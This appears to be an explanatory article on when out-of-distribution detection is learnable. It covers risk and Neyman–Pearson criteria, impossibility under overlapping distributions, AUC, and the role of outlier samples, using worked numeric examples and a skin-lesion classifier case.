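# When can out-of-distribution detection be learned, and what do outlier samples change?

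## What does it mean to learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. A detector accepts inputs from that source and rejects the rest. Detection is needed because a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories cannot, by default, indicate that an input belongs to none of them. Researchers use statistical learning theory to study how many training examples, and of what kind, a learner (the procedure that turns examples into a detector) needs to produce a detector close to the best possible one, though in some settings no number of examples is enough.

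Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions*, developed a neural network for emergency departments from 6,000 photographs of three skin conditions: hives, shingles and cellulitis, a bacterial infection. It correctly labelled 96 of 100 photographs from a hospital that had supplied none of the 6,000. But the network divides a total probability of 1 among the three conditions and outputs the one with the largest share. It would therefore give one of the three labels to a photograph of contact dermatitis, as Lee and colleagues point out, and also to a photograph that shows no skin at all.

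One could withhold the answer whenever the largest share is low. A cut-off of 0.80 would have withheld 6 of the 100 answers, including two of the network's four mistakes. Another mistake had a recorded probability of 1.00, and none of the cut-offs the researchers tried caught it. All 100 photographs showed one of the three trained conditions, so we cannot tell from these figures how a cut-off would treat a carpet or a fourth disease. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) note in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI* that many skin-lesion systems output a prediction for every input and have no explicit means of passing unfamiliar cases to a specialist.

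### Two distributions and two kinds of error

The in-distribution P is the distribution of ordinary inputs that the detector should accept. In the example, P generates photographs of hives, shingles and cellulitis as emergency staff take them. An outlier distribution Q generates inputs that the detector should reject, such as photographs of other skin diseases, carpets, or a mixture of the two. The outlier share π is the fraction of test inputs that come from Q, and it is often unknown. Lee and colleagues found their photographs by searching hospital records for the three diagnoses and did not record how many patients had some other skin disease, so π for those departments can't be calculated from the study.

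An input counts as an outlier here if Q generated it, however common or strange it looks. Other fields use the word differently. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a usage in which, if P is the distribution of cats, a dog is an "anomaly" and a cat of a rare breed is an "outlier". In learning theory, the dog comes from Q, while the rare cat comes from P and the detector should accept it.

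The full task also includes sorting the accepted inputs into classes, which a useful model must be able to do. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) define the task to include both parts. Sorting is ordinary classification, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) leave it out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studying only the choice between accepting and rejecting.

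As a simple example, suppose each input is a single number, P is uniform between 0 and 10, and Q is uniform between 8 and 12. One test input in five is an outlier, so π = 0.2.

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that holds all of its probability. Here the support of P runs from 0 to 10 and the support of Q from 8 to 12, so they overlap between 8 and 10. A support can be far larger than the region where inputs usually fall. The support of a standard bell curve is the whole number line, as Ruff and colleagues note, although about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

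Now take a detector that accepts every number up to 9. Its false alarm rate, the probability that it rejects an input from P, is the probability that P assigns to numbers between 9 and 10, or 0.1. Its miss rate, the probability that it accepts an input from Q, is the probability that Q assigns to numbers between 8 and 9, or 0.25. The risk combines the two in the proportions of the test:

risk = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.13.

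Other cut-offs trade one error for the other:

| Detector accepts numbers up to | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Risk if π = 0.2 | Risk if π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.175 |
| 9.5 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.115 | 0.2125 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

With π = 0.2, the best detector accepts everything up to 10, because an input between 8 and 10 is more likely to be ordinary than an outlier (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 per unit of length, against 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). With π = 0.5, an input in that range is more likely to be an outlier, so the best detector accepts only inputs up to 8.

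The Neyman–Pearson criterion avoids this dependence on π. It sets a limit on the false alarm rate and selects a detector with the lowest miss rate within that limit. Suppose the limit is 0.05. The detector can reject everything above 10 without raising false alarms, since P never produces such numbers. It should then also reject numbers where outliers are densest relative to ordinary inputs, somewhere between 8 and 10. Rejecting the numbers from 9.5 to 10 brings the false alarm rate to 0.05 and lowers the miss rate from 0.5 to 0.375. No detector within the limit does better. Rejecting numbers below 8 would add false alarms without catching any outliers.

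Experimenters often report results in a similar form. In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms with Deep Neural Skin Cancer Classifiers*, Pacheco, Sastry and colleagues (2020) set detectors to accept 95% of ordinary skin-lesion images, a false alarm rate of 5%, and counted the outliers that got through. Using the same network and detection method in both tests, one detector missed 11.6% of images from ImageNet, a general photograph collection, and 23.9% from a set named Derm-Skin. A miss rate therefore depends on both the detector and Q, and it tells readers little unless Q is named.

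### Probably approximately correct learning

The example so far has assumed that P and Q are known, but a learner has only samples. The standard theory of learning from samples is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s and Leslie Valiant in 1984. In its ordinary supervised form, the learner receives labeled examples from the same mixture of P and Q that it will be tested on. It chooses a detector from a hypothesis class, a set of candidates fixed in advance, such as all rules of the form "accept numbers up to t" or all neural networks with a given architecture.

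The accuracy tolerance ε is how much the chosen detector's risk may exceed the lowest risk in the class. The confidence parameter δ is the permitted probability of exceeding that tolerance, since any sample may be unrepresentative. A class is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size that guarantees a risk within ε of the lowest with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of the data.

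In the realizable case, some detector in the class has zero risk. If Q instead covers 11 to 15, for example, every cut-off from 10 up to just below 11 has zero risk. A simple learner sets its cut-off at the largest ordinary number in its sample. It never accepts an outlier and wrongly rejects only the ordinary numbers above that cut-off. Its risk can exceed ε only if the whole sample misses the top slice of ordinary inputs that holds a fraction ε of all test inputs. One example misses this slice with probability 1 − ε, so n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). This bound falls to δ when n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, 60 examples are enough.

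The agnostic case drops the assumption that a perfect detector exists in the class. With Q back at 8 to 12 and π = 0.2, the best cut-off has risk 0.10, and the learner succeeds if its risk is below 0.10 + ε. The class can lack a perfect detector for two reasons. In this example, the same number may come from either distribution, so no rule could be right every time. In other problems, a perfect rule exists but lies outside the class. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medical scans, where a detailed enough scan may settle whether an abnormality is present, but by a rule too complicated for the chosen class. Similarly, no single cut-off on the line is perfect when ordinary inputs fill 0 to 4 and 6 to 10 and outliers fill the gap, although a rule with two cut-offs would be.

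A class's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, determines whether the class can be learned. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can split in every possible way into accepted and rejected. The rules "accept numbers up to t" have VC dimension 1, because they can accept or reject any single number, but of two numbers they cannot accept the larger and reject the smaller. Rules that accept one interval have VC dimension 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. Rules that accept any finite collection of intervals can split every finite set in every way, so their VC dimension is infinite.

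In ordinary supervised classification, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this equivalence for both the realizable and the agnostic case. When the VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives a good estimate of every detector's risk simultaneously, so the learner can safely choose the detector with the fewest errors on the sample. A class of infinite VC dimension can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so for any sample size there is a much larger set on which the training labels do not constrain the remaining labels.

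The VC dimension also determines how many samples are needed. For a class of VC dimension d, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the optimal sample size as proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. For intervals on the line, with ε = δ = 0.05, these expressions come to about 100 and 2,000, before a constant factor. Halving ε doubles the realizable figure and quadruples the agnostic one.

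### Why detection needs a domain space

All of this relies on labeled examples from both P and Q, in the same proportions as the test. A learner that sees only ordinary inputs can still estimate how often each candidate detector raises a false alarm, but it has no data for estimating miss rates. Suppose P again covers 0 to 10 and Q covers either 11 to 15 or −5 to −1. The training sample looks the same either way, so the learner must produce one detector that works in both cases.

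In one respect, Valiant's 1984 model was closer to out-of-distribution detection than to what is now called PAC learning. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Valiant's learner received only positive examples, although it could also ask whether any point it chose was positive. Valiant remarked that one may reasonably discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants and prefer not to discuss that of non-elephants. An outlier detector must still handle non-elephants, and it has no way to ask whether a given point is positive.

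The theory's guarantees therefore apply to a domain space, a set of pairs (P, Q) that the learner must be able to handle. The learner knows the set but not which pair it faces. Supervised PAC guarantees hold for every distribution, but Fang and colleagues stress that a theory of detection must specify which pairs it covers. Knowing the domain space can make up for missing data. For example, suppose the domain space contains all pairs on the line in which Q lies wholly to the right of P. The earlier learner that set its cut-off at the largest ordinary number didn't use the outliers in its sample, so it doesn't need them here. With sixty ordinary examples, its false alarm rate is at most 0.05 with probability at least 0.95, and its miss rate is zero.

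Those 60 examples are enough for every pair in the set. The set is therefore uniformly learnable, meaning that one sample size is enough for all pairs at a given accuracy and confidence. Garov and Chaudhuri contrast this with a weaker notion, non-uniform learnability, in which the learner always reaches the wanted accuracy with the wanted confidence, but the sample size it needs may depend on the pair. Because the pair is unknown, the learner needs its own rule for when to stop drawing examples, and it must eventually stop.

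A toy example shows the difference. Suppose every input is a whole number, P gives equal probability to k different numbers, and Q produces only numbers that P never does. The value of k is finite but unknown, and it has no upper limit. Suppose also that the learner accepts exactly the numbers it has seen. No sample size fixed in advance is enough, because k may be a million times larger, and then the learner would reject almost every ordinary test input. But the learner can check its progress by listing the numbers seen so far and drawing a fresh batch from P. If the batch contains nothing new, it stops; otherwise it extends the list and draws a slightly longer batch. If the numbers missing from the list had a total probability under P of more than ε, a long batch would be very unlikely to contain nothing new, and suitable batch lengths keep the total chance of stopping too early below δ.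 The learner therefore succeeds for every k, but the number of draws it needs grows with k.

Definitions in the literature also differ on whether the learner knows the outlier share π. Fang and colleagues treat it as unknown, and their strong form of learnability requires a single detector that comes close to the lowest risk at every value of π. Garov and Chaudhuri let the learner know π. They prove that this makes no difference in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, it makes their standard easier to meet.

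### Four kinds of training data

A domain space limits what Q might be before any data arrive. Extra samples can narrow it further, and the results in this field depend heavily on which of four kinds of training data the learner has:

- With samples from P alone, the learner knows that every example is ordinary and has no example of anything else.
- With P and auxiliary outliers, the learner also has examples that it knows to be outliers, from distributions that may or may not include the one in the test.
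- With P and a reference distribution, the learner also has samples from some broad distribution, which it uses in place of the missing outliers.
- With P and an unlabeled mixture, the learner also has a batch of inputs of which some come from P and some from Q, without knowing which are which.

Practitioners often have only ordinary samples to train on. Ruff and colleagues observe that labeled anomalies often do not exist, and that those that do seldom cover every way an input can be anomalous. A common remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the detector to distinguish ordinary samples from a large and varied collection of other data. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives C4, a large body of web text, as an example of such a collection for language tasks, and adds that some tasks have nothing comparable. For instance, a developer who wants to recognize faulty machines by their sound can record plenty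 of healthy machines but may have no such collection of other sounds.

The collection may include some of the outliers used in the eventual test. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the usual formulation of outlier exposure permits this partial overlap, but its own benchmark forbids it so that no test outliers leak into training. Whether the collection counts as auxiliary outliers or as a reference sample depends on what the learner may assume about its contents. If somebody has checked that a folder of web photographs contains no hives, shingles or cellulitis, each photograph is a known outlier. Without that check, the folder is a sample from a broad distribution that may contain some ordinary inputs.

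Unlabeled mixtures are often the easiest data to collect, because a system in use receives one every day. For example, an emergency department's skin photographs are an unlabeled mixture until someone attaches diagnoses. Learning theorists study the same setting as learning from positive and unlabeled examples. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) mentions medical records as a source of such data when they list confirmed cases of a condition but leave healthy people unlabeled.

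## Why does overlap between ordinary inputs and outliers prevent learning?

In the earlier example, where P covered 0 to 10 and Q covered 8 to 12, the right decision between 8 and 10 depended on π. A learner that doesn't know π must still choose one detector, and additional ordinary examples don't help it choose. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds an impossibility theorem on this difficulty. Under mild conditions, no learner can succeed on a domain space that contains even one overlapping pair, if success means coming close to the lowest risk in the hypothesis class at every value of π.

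In this setting, two distributions overlap if both have positive density throughout some region of positive size. A shared boundary point is not enough. If P is uniform on 0 to 1 and Q is uniform on 1 to 2, their supports touch at 1, but both distributions produce exactly 1 with probability zero.

### The linear condition

One detector's risk is a weighted average of its two error rates, so plotting it against π gives a straight line from the false alarm rate at π = 0 to the miss rate at π = 1.

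Now plot the lowest risk in the class at each π. This curve follows the lower edge of all the detectors' lines. It starts at the lowest false alarm rate in the class and ends at the lowest miss rate. Between them it either runs straight or bulges upward. The linear condition is the requirement that it run straight:

lowest risk at π = (1 − π) × lowest false alarm rate + π × lowest miss rate, for every π.

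The left side uses one detector for both error rates, while the right side may take the lowest false alarm rate from one detector and the lowest miss rate from another. The two sides are equal exactly when, for any tolerance, some single detector comes within that tolerance of both minima. To see why equality implies that such a detector exists, suppose the two sides are equal and pick a detector whose risk at π = 1/2 is within ε of the lowest. The average of its two error rates then exceeds the average of the two minima by at most ε. Since neither rate can be below its own minimum, neither can exceed it by more than 2ε.

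A learner can succeed only if this condition holds. The training examples come from P whatever the value of π, so for a given sample size the learner has one average false alarm rate and one average miss rate. Its average risk is therefore a straight line in π. If the learner succeeds, these lines approach the lowest-risk curve at every π as the sample grows. Straight lines can only converge to a straight line, so a learner cannot succeed when the curve bends.

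Fang and colleagues found the condition by plotting such curves. They trained a common detector, the free-energy method, on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples, and its average risk formed a straight line each time. The lowest achievable risk also formed a straight line when P and Q did not overlap, but it bent when they did.

If the domain space contains only one pair (P, Q), with π free to vary, the linear condition is also sufficient. The proof uses a learner whose output depends only on the number of examples, n, and not on the examples themselves. It outputs a detector whose error rates are both within 2/n of their minima, and the linear condition guarantees that such a detector exists. This is possible because the learner can be designed for a specific domain space, and here the domain space specifies P and Q exactly.

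### From overlap to impossibility

The theorem on overlap assumes that some pair in the domain space overlaps and that, for that pair, the class can bring the false alarm rate to zero with one detector and the miss rate to zero with another. The second assumption is easy to meet, because a detector that accepts everything never raises a false alarm and one that rejects everything never misses an outlier.

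Under these assumptions, the right-hand side of the linear condition is zero at every π. The left-hand side is not. To show this, consider the regions where both densities are at least 1, at least 1/2, at least 1/3, and so on. Together these regions make up the whole overlap, so at least one of them has positive size. Call its size s and its density bound c. At each point in it, a detector either accepts, and errs on outliers with density at least πc, or rejects, and errs on ordinary inputs with density at least (1 − π)c. Every detector's risk is therefore at least

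min(π, 1 − π) × c × s,

which is positive whenever π lies strictly between 0 and 1. The linear condition fails, and no learner succeeds.

Garov and Chaudhuri give a sharper bound. If P and Q have densities p and q, every detector has a risk of at least the integral of min{(1 − π)p(x), πq(x)} over the overlap. An overlapping pair therefore always belongs to the agnostic case, however rich the class of detectors.

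No class of detectors can be learned over the space of all domains unless its detectors agree on every input. Suppose two detectors in the class disagree about some input x, and let P and Q both produce x every time. The detector that accepts x has a false alarm rate of zero and risk π, while the one that rejects x has a miss rate of zero and risk 1 − π. Every detector in the class has one of these two risks, so the lowest risk is min(π, 1 − π), which bends at π = 1/2. Every training set consists only of copies of x, so it gives no information about which detector to choose. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary supervised learning, but here even a class of two detectors cannot be learned if they disagree on any input.

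Common neural-network detectors also meet the theorem's second assumption. In their 2024 extension, Fang and colleagues prove that a single overlapping pair rules out learning for fully connected networks when all ordinary inputs form one class. The result also covers detectors that put a threshold on a network's largest class probability or free-energy score. The case of several ordinary classes is less settled. The detector must then also sort ordinary inputs into their classes, and sorting mistakes count toward its error on those inputs. If the classes overlap, that error cannot reach zero and the theorem no longer applies. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some of these cases.

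The theorem also does not apply if the class of detectors is limited enough. If the class contains a single detector, the lowest-risk curve is that detector's own straight line, and the learner succeeds by outputting it. The detector may be useless, but the learner only has to match the best detector in the class.

### Two overlapping intervals

Suppose ordinary inputs follow P, uniform on [0, 2], and outliers follow Q, uniform on [1, 3], so each density is 1/2 on its interval. Let the class contain every possible detector. Numbers below 1 are always ordinary, so a sensible detector accepts them, and numbers above 2 are always outliers, so it rejects them. Sensible detectors can differ only on numbers between 1 and 2, which could come from either distribution.

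Suppose it accepts a fraction p of that stretch. Half of P's probability lies there, so the false alarm rate is (1 − p)/2. Half of Q's probability lies there too, so the miss rate is p/2. The risk is

(1 − π)(1 − p)/2 + πp/2.

If π is below 1/2, the best choice is p = 1, with risk π/2. If π is above 1/2, the best choice is p = 0, with risk (1 − π)/2. The lowest risk is min(π, 1 − π)/2. It rises from 0 at π = 0 to 1/4 at π = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at π = 1, but the linear condition would require it to be 0 for every π.

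| Outlier share π | Accept up to 2 (p = 1) | Accept up to 1.5 (p = 1/2) | Accept up to 1 (p = 0) | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A detector's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by (1 − p)(1 − 2π)/2 when π is below 1/2, and by p(2π − 1)/2 when π is above it. This excess approaches (1 − p)/2 as π nears 0 and p/2 as π nears 1. The two limits add to 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4. Setting p = 1/2 makes both limits 1/4, and the risk is then 0.25 at every π.

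A learner that chooses p at random, or lets it depend on the sample, does no better. Its average risk depends only on its average p, so the same sum applies. The worst-case excess risk is at least 1/4 however many examples the learner has.

### The unknown outlier share

In the two-interval example, the learner was given P and Q exactly but still failed because it lacked π. Auxiliary outliers therefore cannot fix this failure, even if they come from the same distribution as the test outliers. At best, an unlimited supply would reveal Q, which the learner already had.

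Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish three situations: π is fixed and known, π is fixed but unknown, or π may take any value and the detector must do well at all of them. They prove that knowing π makes no difference in the realizable case. To see why, suppose π is known to be 0.2 and we want a risk of at most 0.05 at every π. We train the detector to have a risk of at most 0.01 at π = 0.2. Since 0.8 times the false alarm rate plus 0.2 times the miss rate is then at most 0.01, the false alarm rate is at most 0.0125 and the miss rate is at most 0.05. The risk at any other π is a weighted average of these two rates, so it is also at most 0.05.

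This argument works only when the lowest possible risk is zero. With overlap, a small excess over the lowest risk at one π does not limit both error rates in this way. In the two-interval example, the detector that accepts up to 2 is optimal at π = 0.2, even though its miss rate is 1/2. The optimal detector depends on π, so a learner with no information about π must, as Garov and Chaudhuri put it, essentially guess.

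Knowing π removes the obstacle. If the learner also has samples from the test Q, it can weight its errors on the two samples by 1 − π and π, and the task becomes ordinary agnostic classification. The lowest possible risk is still above zero. For the two intervals with π = 0.2, it is 0.10, however much data the detector has.

Sometimes the learner doesn't need outlier samples either. Suppose it is given that π = 0.2, that P is uniform on an interval of length 2, and that Q is uniform on the same interval moved 1 to the right, but not where P begins. It can accept everything up to the largest ordinary number in its sample. Each unit of the overlap that it rejects adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the risk through false alarms and removes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 through caught outliers, a net increase of 0.3. The excess is above 0.05 only if the cut-off falls more than 1/6 short of the end of P, which requires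 every example to fall below the top twelfth of P. With 35 examples, the chance of this is (11/12)³⁵, or just under 0.05. The learner can therefore succeed with ordinary samples alone despite the overlap, provided that π is known and the domain space ties Q closely to P.

Rough knowledge of π can also be enough. For the two intervals, accepting inputs up to 2 is optimal for every π up to 1/2, so the learner only needs to know that outliers make up at most half of the test inputs. In general, the best detector rejects x when π is greater than p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). If this ratio varies across the overlap, the learner must know π more precisely to place the boundary well. It may be able to estimate π from an unlabeled batch of test inputs, but only under assumptions about P and Q.

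Garov and Chaudhuri also question whether risk is the right measure inside an overlap. Even when P and Q are known, an input there could have come from either, and a classifier that later sorts the accepted inputs will treat two identical ones alike. They suggest requiring instead that the accepted inputs follow a distribution close to P. Meeting that standard still requires knowing π. For the two intervals, test inputs have density (1 − π)/2 below 1 and density 1/2 between 1 and 2. To make the accepted inputs uniform on [0, 2], the detector would have to accept everything below 1 and each input in the overlap with probability 1 − π.

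### Fixing the false alarm rate

The Neyman–Pearson criterion does remove the dependence on π. Suppose the false alarm rate for the two intervals may be at most a, where a is between 0 and 1/2. As in the earlier example, the best detector rejects everything that P never produces and then part of the overlap. Since P has density 1/2, it can reject a length of 2a from the overlap, which leaves a miss rate of 1/2 − a. With a limit of 0.05, the miss rate is 0.45, whether outliers are rare or common.

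When p and q are known, the general solution is a likelihood ratio test, which rejects the inputs with the lowest values of p(x)/q(x) until it reaches the permitted false alarm rate. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate has a lower miss rate. In the example, the ratio is 1 throughout the overlap, so it doesn't matter which part of the overlap the detector rejects.

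Under this criterion, outlier samples become useful again. The learner estimates false alarm rates from P and miss rates from Q, and it has a single target. Somebody must still choose the limit a, which now determines how the detector treats the overlap. With a = 0, the detector accepts all of the overlap, which is also the right choice under the risk criterion when π is below 1/2. It rejects all of the overlap when a = 1/2, which matches the risk criterion when π is above 1/2. Overlap still makes some errors unavoidable, and in this example the two error rates always add up to at least 1/2.

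### Ranking inputs by AUC

Many detectors give higher scores to inputs that seem more ordinary, then apply a threshold. Experimenters often evaluate the scores without choosing a threshold, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random ordinary input scores higher than a random outlier, with ties counted as half. A perfect score function has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5.

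AUC depends on P and Q but not on π. For the two intervals, the best score function ranks numbers below 1 highest, the overlap next and numbers above 2 lowest. It can misrank an ordinary input and an outlier only when both fall in the overlap. This happens a quarter of the time, and the function gets half of those comparisons wrong, so the AUC is 7/8. A learner given this pair in advance can output this score function, so overlap lowers the best AUC for a single pair but does not prevent learning.

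The difficulty returns when several outlier distributions are possible. Fang and colleagues give a linear condition for AUC as well, in which the mixing is between two outlier distributions, Q and Q′, that share the same P. For every weight w between 0 and 1, the condition is:

best AUC against the mixture wQ + (1 − w)Q′ = w × best AUC against Q + (1 − w) × best AUC against Q′.

The argument for AUC resembles the one for risk. A learner that sees only samples from P behaves the same way whether the test outliers come from Q, Q′ or a mixture of them. If its AUC is close to the best possible against both Q and Q′, its AUC against the mixture must be close to the weighted average of those two best values. The best AUC against the mixture can't be higher than this average, so it must equal the average.

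A case with two possible inputs, x and y, shows how the condition fails. P produces each half the time, Q always produces x, and Q′ always produces y. Against Q, the best score function ranks x below y. An ordinary input then scores higher than the outlier half the time and ties with it half the time, so the AUC is 0.75. Against Q′, the opposite ranking also achieves 0.75. But an equal mixture of Q and Q′ is identical to P, so every score function has an AUC of 0.5 against it. Any score function's AUCs against Q and Q′ therefore average 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more below the best possible.

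This case is enough to prove the AUC theorem for the space of all domains, by which no class of score functions is learnable there if it contains two functions that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Fang and colleagues also show more generally that the linear condition fails when Q and Q′ each overlap some of P's probability that the other doesn't, and the class contains the best possible rankings against each.

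### Outliers hidden inside the ordinary distribution

The learner in the AUC example failed because it didn't know Q. Learners fail for the same reason under the risk and Neyman–Pearson criteria, even when π is known. For any detector that accepts 95% of P, Q could be P restricted to the inputs that the detector accepts, in which case it would miss every outlier.

Overlap can prevent learning even when the outlier distribution Q is quite different from the ordinary distribution P and would be easy to detect if it were known. Suppose the interval [0, 2] is divided into 100 equal cells, P is uniform on the whole interval, and Q is uniform on one unknown cell. The learner is given the outlier fraction, π = 0.2, but only ordinary examples. If its detector rejects a fraction f of the interval, its miss rate averages 1 − f over the 100 possible cells. Its average risk is therefore 0.8f + 0.2(1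 − f), which is at least 0.2. A detector that rejects only the correct cell has a risk of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. For at least one cell, the learner's risk exceeds this by at least 0.192, however many ordinary examples it has. In this example, a single sample from Q would identify the cell.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved a related result that covers every threshold on a score at once. If a score assigns equal values to enough different inputs, there is a Q different from P on which the detector does no better than random guessing, even if the score is computed from exact knowledge of P.

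The proof constructs Q by moving probability between inputs with the same score, so scores have the same distribution under Q as under P. At any threshold, the detector therefore rejects the same fraction of outliers as of ordinary inputs, and the AUC is 0.5. For example, let P be a standard two-dimensional bell curve and let the score be its density, which depends only on the distance from the center. Draw a point from P and, if its coordinates have opposite signs, flip the sign of the second. The resulting distribution leaves half of the plane empty, but each point stays at the same distance from the center, so the score cannot be used to distinguish this distribution from P.

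Since the best ranking against a known Q depends on p(x)/q(x), ranking by the exact p(x) alone can work worse than ranking by an inaccurate estimate of it. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with Glow, an image generator that assigns a density to every image. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the true P, so they could compute its density exactly. They then partially trained a smaller model on 40,000 images generated by the first. With photographs of celebrities as outliers, the true density gave an AUC of 0.96, and the smaller model's estimate gave 0.98.

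### Do real ordinary inputs and outliers overlap?

Image generators trained on CIFAR-10 often assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Some researchers concluded that house numbers lie inside the support of CIFAR-10, in a region of high density but tiny total probability. If so, P and Q would overlap. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the result to errors in the fitted models, because they would not expect even an infinite sample from the CIFAR-10 distribution to contain a house number.

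A small error in a model can make outliers more probable than ordinary images. Suppose the ordinary distribution P gives equal probability to a million images, and the outlier distribution Q produces 100 others. If a model moves 0.01% of the probability from the ordinary images and spreads it evenly over the outliers, each outlier becomes slightly more probable than any ordinary image. The model would still generate an outlier only once in 10,000 draws, and its average log-likelihood on ordinary images would fall by only about 0.0001.

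They also trained the generative model PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST clothing images and used its density to distinguish them from handwritten digits. The AUC was 0.097, far worse than chance. When they trained the same architecture with the added objective of assigning low density to digits, the AUC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood on clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. An AUC this close to 1 would be impossible if the two distributions overlapped substantially, so the original failure on this pair was due to the model rather than to overlap.

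Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether the supports of CIFAR-10 and the house numbers are disjoint. Overlap is more plausible when outliers resemble ordinary inputs, as when the ordinary inputs come from CIFAR-10 and the outliers from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories. Fang and colleagues suggest that some tasks of this kind involve overlap, and they leave open when detection is feasible in those tasks.

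## If ordinary inputs and outliers never overlap, are ordinary samples enough?

Ordinary samples are not enough in general. When the supports of P and Q are disjoint, a detector that accepts exactly the support of P makes no errors at any value of π. But a learner with samples from P alone must still work out where that support ends, with no outliers to check whether it accepts too much. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjoint supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. They then look for further assumptions under which ordinary samples are enough.

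Fang and colleagues had already proved an impossibility theorem for disjoint supports, but it applies to classes of finite VC dimension and depends on the limits of what such classes can express. Garov and Chaudhuri let the learner output any detector. In the realizable case, this freedom cannot make learning harder, so their impossibility results also hold for every smaller class that contains the perfect detectors.

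Disjoint supports also let us study detection separately from sorting ordinary inputs into classes. If one learner can detect outliers and another can sort ordinary inputs, a combined learner can do both by running each with half the permitted error and half the permitted chance of failure. If the supports overlap, this combination may not work. Suppose 40% of inputs are outliers (π = 0.4), two ordinary classes are equally common, and both classes and the outliers are uniform between 0 and 1. The best detector accepts everything, because 60% of inputs are ordinary. But the sorter then mislabels half of the ordinary inputs, for a total error of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Rejecting everything would give an error of 0.6.

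### Gaps too narrow to find

A slightly simplified version of Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses a domain space with two kinds of pairs:

- In the plain pair, P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and Q always produces the number 2.
- In a gapped pair, Q always produces some number y between 0 and 1. P is uniform on the same interval except for a narrow gap centered on y.

The domain space contains a gapped pair for every y and every sufficiently small gap width. In each pair, the supports are disjoint, and a detector that accepts every point in the interval except one has zero risk.

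Any learner run on the plain pair may choose when to stop, but it must eventually stop, so there is some number M such that it almost always stops within M examples. For a gap of width w around y, the probability that at least one of M examples from the plain P falls in the gap is at most Mw. If M is a million and w is one billionth, that is at most 0.001. When no example falls in the gap, the sample looks exactly like one from the gapped P, so the learner behaves the same way.

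Let a(y) be the probability that the learner, run on the plain pair, outputs a detector that accepts y. If the learner is run on a gapped pair with a narrow enough gap, its detector accepts y with almost the same probability. Since y is the only outlier in the gapped pair, the learner's average miss rate there is about a(y).

Suppose the learner's average risk is at most λ on every pair. Then πa(y) can be at most λ, so a(y) is at most λ/π for every y. On average, the detector learned from the plain pair therefore accepts at most a fraction λ/π of the interval. Its false alarm rate is at least 1 − λ/π, which contributes at least (1 − π)(1 − λ/π) to the risk. This contribution must also be at most λ, and rearranging gives

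λ ≥ π(1 − π).

With π = 0.2, there are therefore pairs for every learner on which its average risk is at least 0.16 or arbitrarily close to it, even though each pair has a perfect detector. A non-uniform learner required to come within 0.05 of zero risk with probability at least 0.95 would need an average risk of at most 0.10.

The bound is higher if we count both kinds of error on the gapped pairs. Averaging over all positions of y, as in the earlier example with 100 cells, shows that the learner's average risk is at least about the smaller of π and 1 − π. With π = 0.2, the bound is about 0.2. A detector that accepts everything already has that risk, so ordinary examples don't help in the worst case.

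In the earlier example with whole numbers, the learner could succeed by accepting exactly the numbers it had seen, but on a continuous interval, the numbers it has seen always have total probability zero under P. A single example from Q would reveal y.

Memorizing every possible digital image is impractical for a learner, although it is possible in principle because the number of images is finite. There are about 10^7398 possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per color channel.

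### The conjecture that the construction refutes

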